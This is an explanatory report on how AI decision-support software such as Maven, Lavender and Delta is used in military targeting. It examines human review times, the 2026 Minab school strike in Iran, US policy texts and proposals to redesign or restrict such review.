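Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through six stages. The attack uses kinds of software that Airwars says advanced militaries already have. Armed forces prescribe human review at several of these stages. Under the 2018 edition of American joint targeting doctrine, for example, analysts "vet" a target by checking the intelligence behind it. Staff then "validate" it by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

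| Stage | What software may do | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data | Scans satellite images for changes; translates intercepted messages | Seldom possible for every item |
| Surveillance | Alerts an analyst when a phone enters a watched area | Analyst decides whether to investigate |
| Identification | Labels a building, or scores how likely a person is to be a fighter | Analysts vet the intelligence |
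| Selection | Ranks targets and proposes weapons | Staff validate the target; a commander approves it |
| Strike | Recognises people and objects in a drone's video | Commander or crew can call off the attack while there is time |
| Assessment | Compares images from before and after | Analysts judge the damage and any harm to civilians |

Reviewers at later stages depend on the results of earlier ones. In the fictional Airwars story, software translates a text message as "launching soon", and no translator is free to check it. The system then rates the phone's owner 7 out of 10 for likely membership of the enemy force, just enough to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review his posts, contacts and movements, skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating. The commander receives an intelligence report in which the doubtful translation could look like an established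 fact. Because the story is invented, the three minutes are not evidence of how long real reviews take.

### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Senior officials said the system helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

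Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which anonymous officials said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials also said that staff in earlier conflicts had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. The work included assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives, so some of the time saved may have been time for checking.

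Claude, a language model from Anthropic, was used with Maven, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's figure is also suspiciously close to the number of targets that American forces struck. If both numbers are right, commanders either attacked nearly everything the software suggested or took many of their targets from elsewhere. Alternatively, someone may have confused suggestions with strikes.

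Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process large amounts of information while humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement describes who was supposed to decide, but not how long anyone spent on a target or how often reviewers rejected one.

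### Gaza and Ukraine

The most detailed figures on human review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely individuals were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, that officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target, and that the system was known to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, the software would have wrongly marked up to 3,700 people before review.

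The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly true, since the officers were describing practice and the military was describing its rule. Only records of individual decisions could establish how often analysts followed that rule. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) also mentions reviews lasting "mere seconds" in Gaza but cites no source.

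Less is public about a second Israeli system, Gospel. Reporters have not established what data it uses, although experts suspect a mix of drone video, intercepted communications and patterns of behaviour (Kreps, 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). A commander who can't trace a recommendation to its data would struggle to explain why a strike occurred.

In Ukraine, the Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, and its developers have added automated target recognition. Kreps reports that they changed the live software while units were fighting, with updates arriving in days. Quick updates help commanders respond to new enemy tactics, but crews may find that the software no longer behaves as it did in rehearsal.

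Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that targeting in Ukraine has sped up from hours to minutes. Like the Iranian figures, this is a weak measure of human review, because faster sensors and faster approval would both shorten the total. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for Livingstone's (2026) *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* saw the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

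### How much time each target could get

A planner can estimate the average review time from the number of reviewers and the rate of targets. Let *R* be the number of reviewers on duty at any moment, *f* the share of their time that they spend reviewing, *T* the length of the operation, *N* the number of targets and *k* the number of people who must review each one. The average time that each reviewer can spend on a target is

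*t* = *RfT*/(*Nk*).

If 20 reviewers are always on duty, each spends three quarters of the time reviewing, and one person reviews each target, they can spend 21.6 minutes per target on average when there are 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The number of targets resembles a reported figure, but the other values are assumptions for illustration.

| Changed assumption | Time per reviewer for each target |
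|---|---|
| None | 21.6 minutes |
| Two people must review each target | 10.8 minutes |
| Reviewers reject half of the nominations, so they need 2,000 | 10.8 minutes |
| Only five reviewers are on duty | 5.4 minutes |
| The 1,000 targets arrive in one hour | 54 seconds |

The last row matches a rate that the United States reportedly aims to reach, according to Hehir. Reviewers in Iran may have had much more time than shown here, because planners could prepare targets before the first day. They may have had less if one officer had to approve most of the list.

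The formula can also show how many people a protocol needs. If two people must each spend 30 minutes on every target, 1,000 targets in a day require 60,000 minutes of review. A post staffed around the clock provides 1,080 minutes of review a day, so the headquarters needs 56 posts, or 168 people working eight-hour shifts. A commander without enough people has to accept fewer targets or shorter reviews.

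An average review time does not show how long reviewers spend on each target. Suppose a rule picks out 50 of the 1,000 targets for a two-hour check, for example because their records are old or they are close to civilian buildings. With the original 20 reviewers, the other 950 still get about 16 minutes each. This improves the review without adding staff if the rule picks the 50 targets that most need the longer check.

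### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Zee News reports that analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American weapon that Iran does not have. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the US government had not directly accepted blame.

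The school had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area from 2017. These facts are among the best established because others can check the images.

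What happened inside the military is less certain. Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express. The Decoder relays the same account from the Los Angeles Times. The military also attributed the strike to outdated targeting data in a preliminary finding reported in March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

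#### What AI did and did not do

No public evidence shows that software chose the school on its own. Semafor's sources blamed people, and Hehir, a critic of military AI, acknowledges that most accounts give human error as the main cause. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

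These explanations are compatible. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, staff relied on the software for an essential check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. Similarly, in the Cali air crash, nobody was responsible for checking the speed brake. In the Minab case, people may have shown automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was correct.

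More time alone might not have prevented the strike. Semafor reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite photos, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Officials cited by Bloomberg said nobody from the teams that assess civilian harm reviewed the site, although their work includes checking whether civilians are present.

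The officials also said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. An attacker may have good reason to strike many targets at once, since surprise is lost after the first explosion, but simultaneous strikes did not require short preparation. Planners could have delayed the opening day or left unverified buildings off the first list.

Palantir later added a function that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but this doesn't show how many errors it misses or how many false warnings it gives. The protocol must also specify whether a flag stops a strike until someone resolves it. If the flag only appears on a screen, busy reviewers may ignore it, much as hospital staff acknowledged sepsis alerts without changing treatment.

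An attacker's legal duty to take feasible precautions applies whether a person or a program misses the change. Human Rights Watch concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to meet this duty. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

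### What the official rules cover

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which must allow people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. It generally does not cover software like Maven. A review of whether a missile reliably hits the coordinates it receives would not detect a school at that location.

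| Text | Does it cover decision support? | What it sets out |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No, it covers weapons | Reviews of weapons and appropriate human judgment |
| The Department's AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes | Mainly faster adoption, including AI for battle management |
| Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Yes | Caution about relying on AI, and a larger future role for it |
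| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (June 2026) | Yes, as part of AI for national security | Reliable, controllable AI, and an update of Directive 3000.09 |

The targeting doctrine bears most directly on how people approve targets, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine calls for caution about over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. The doctrine also anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under such a protocol, an attack could go ahead without approval if the reviewer was too busy to respond.

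A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may be consistent with the doctrine, because the official described present practice and the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future. But "in the loop" doesn't specify a minimum review time or what the human must check.

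President Trump's memorandum of 5 June also requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The memorandum revoked some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Oliverio still treated the 2023 version as current two weeks after that deadline, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has updated it since. An update limited to weapons would leave software that nominates targets outside the directive.

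*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The command's name suggests that it will deal mainly with autonomous weapons, so it may do little to change how people review nominated targets.

### Whether an approval shows control

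On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio reports that witnesses disputed whether pressing an approval button demonstrates human control. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), explicitly includes decision support systems and lists five witnesses from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The testimony is therefore useful for its arguments but isn't evidence of how military reviewers behaved.

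If reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 targets nominated by software, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may hardly be looking. A commander could find out which by planting faulty targets in an exercise. If reviewers reject only 10 of 40 planted targets, they are catching 25 percent of the errors. The exercise should have the same pace and staffing as a real operation, because reviewers who catch most errors in 20 minutes may catch few in one minute.

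### Speed, redesign and prohibition

Supporters of faster approval argue that human review takes time and an adversary may skip it. The new doctrine states that future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require fully autonomous systems. The argument for speed is strongest for a mobile missile launcher, where caution can lead to deaths on the reviewer's own side, and weakest for a building. Software might also apply a check more consistently than an exhausted officer. But the argument depends on the software finding the right targets. At an error rate of 1 percent, 1,000 strikes a day would include ten on the wrong targets.

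Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that troops have to be very careful about how they use AI in delivering lethal force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but proposes redesigning it rather than abandoning it. Allied governments would agree on which judgments to leave to humans before fully integrating AI systems. He draws on British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. A lawful strike might still divide a coalition or turn a community against the soldiers who rely on its cooperation. No fixed rule settles such questions,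 so they are a good use of the time that software saves elsewhere.

Kreps suggests more specific rules. Forces could act immediately on high-confidence identifications, but would send medium-confidence ones to a person for review and gather more information on low-confidence ones. Allies would use the same thresholds because otherwise, as in her example, one team might fire on a recommendation while another with the same data waits for review.

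Confidence alone would be a poor trigger for review, however, because software that matched the Minab site to its old military record could have assigned the match high confidence and still been wrong. A better rule would also require review when a record is old, when new images differ from it, or when public maps show a school. Bloomberg News reports that several targeting experts hope for an automated check against public maps. Such a check would be useful because it draws on information from outside the military database.

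Others argue that governments should prohibit some uses. Hehir calls for binding rules that require meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and cites the Red Cross's support for a ban on those that target people. Part of her argument is that the law of war requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage strike by strike. If 1,000 strikes in a day each killed ten civilians and each was lawful by itself, 10,000 civilians would die and no single assessment would cover the total.

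Anthropic has taken a narrower position, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. The company argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better technology would weaken the reliability objection but not Hehir's, because she thinks that software able to distinguish friend from foe could also be used to kill members of a particular group.

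A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike if, as officials maintain, people approved the targets. To cover such cases, governments would have to restrict how militaries nominate and approve targets, for example by banning scores that mark individuals for attack or by limiting how many targets each reviewer may approve in an hour. Inspectors would find these limits hard to verify. Summers observes that states can ban a physical weapon more easily than they can regulate a judgment within a larger process.

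The failures that officials describe in the Minab case include unconnected databases and a check that nobody was clearly responsible for. The available evidence therefore favours redesigning the review process over simply adding more approvals, but it doesn't show that a redesigned review could keep up with 1,000 targets a day.

### What outsiders can establish

Journalists can establish physical facts, such as which missile hit a building and when a wall appeared, because others can examine the same fragments and images. Their accounts of internal decisions depend on officials who may be protecting themselves or their organisation. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Zee News, The New Indian Express, Hindustan Times and The Straits Times all relay findings from Bloomberg's investigation, so together they count as one source for those findings.

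Even legislators have lacked basic information about AI's role in targeting. According to Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target. An American senator quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* said there was no reason to believe that AI was involved in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for a fact. Her statement conflicts with what senior officials said about Maven.

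As with the air-defence accidents, known mistakes are not enough to calculate an error rate. People discover some mistakes late or never, and a mistaken strike on a school attracts more attention than one on an empty warehouse. A fair test would need the number of targets the software nominated, how many of them reviewers rejected, how long the reviews took and how many approved targets proved to be wrong. It would also need the same figures for targets that people found without the software, since human analysts make mistakes too.

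Some of these records may not exist. According to Hehir, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Kreps proposes that every recommendation include its time, software version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence. Investigators would also need to know which evidence the reviewer opened before approving the recommendation.

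The full Minab report could answer some of these questions. According to The Straits Times, officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said in October that the investigation was continuing. The newspaper also reports that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. A draft House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon kept the investigation open.
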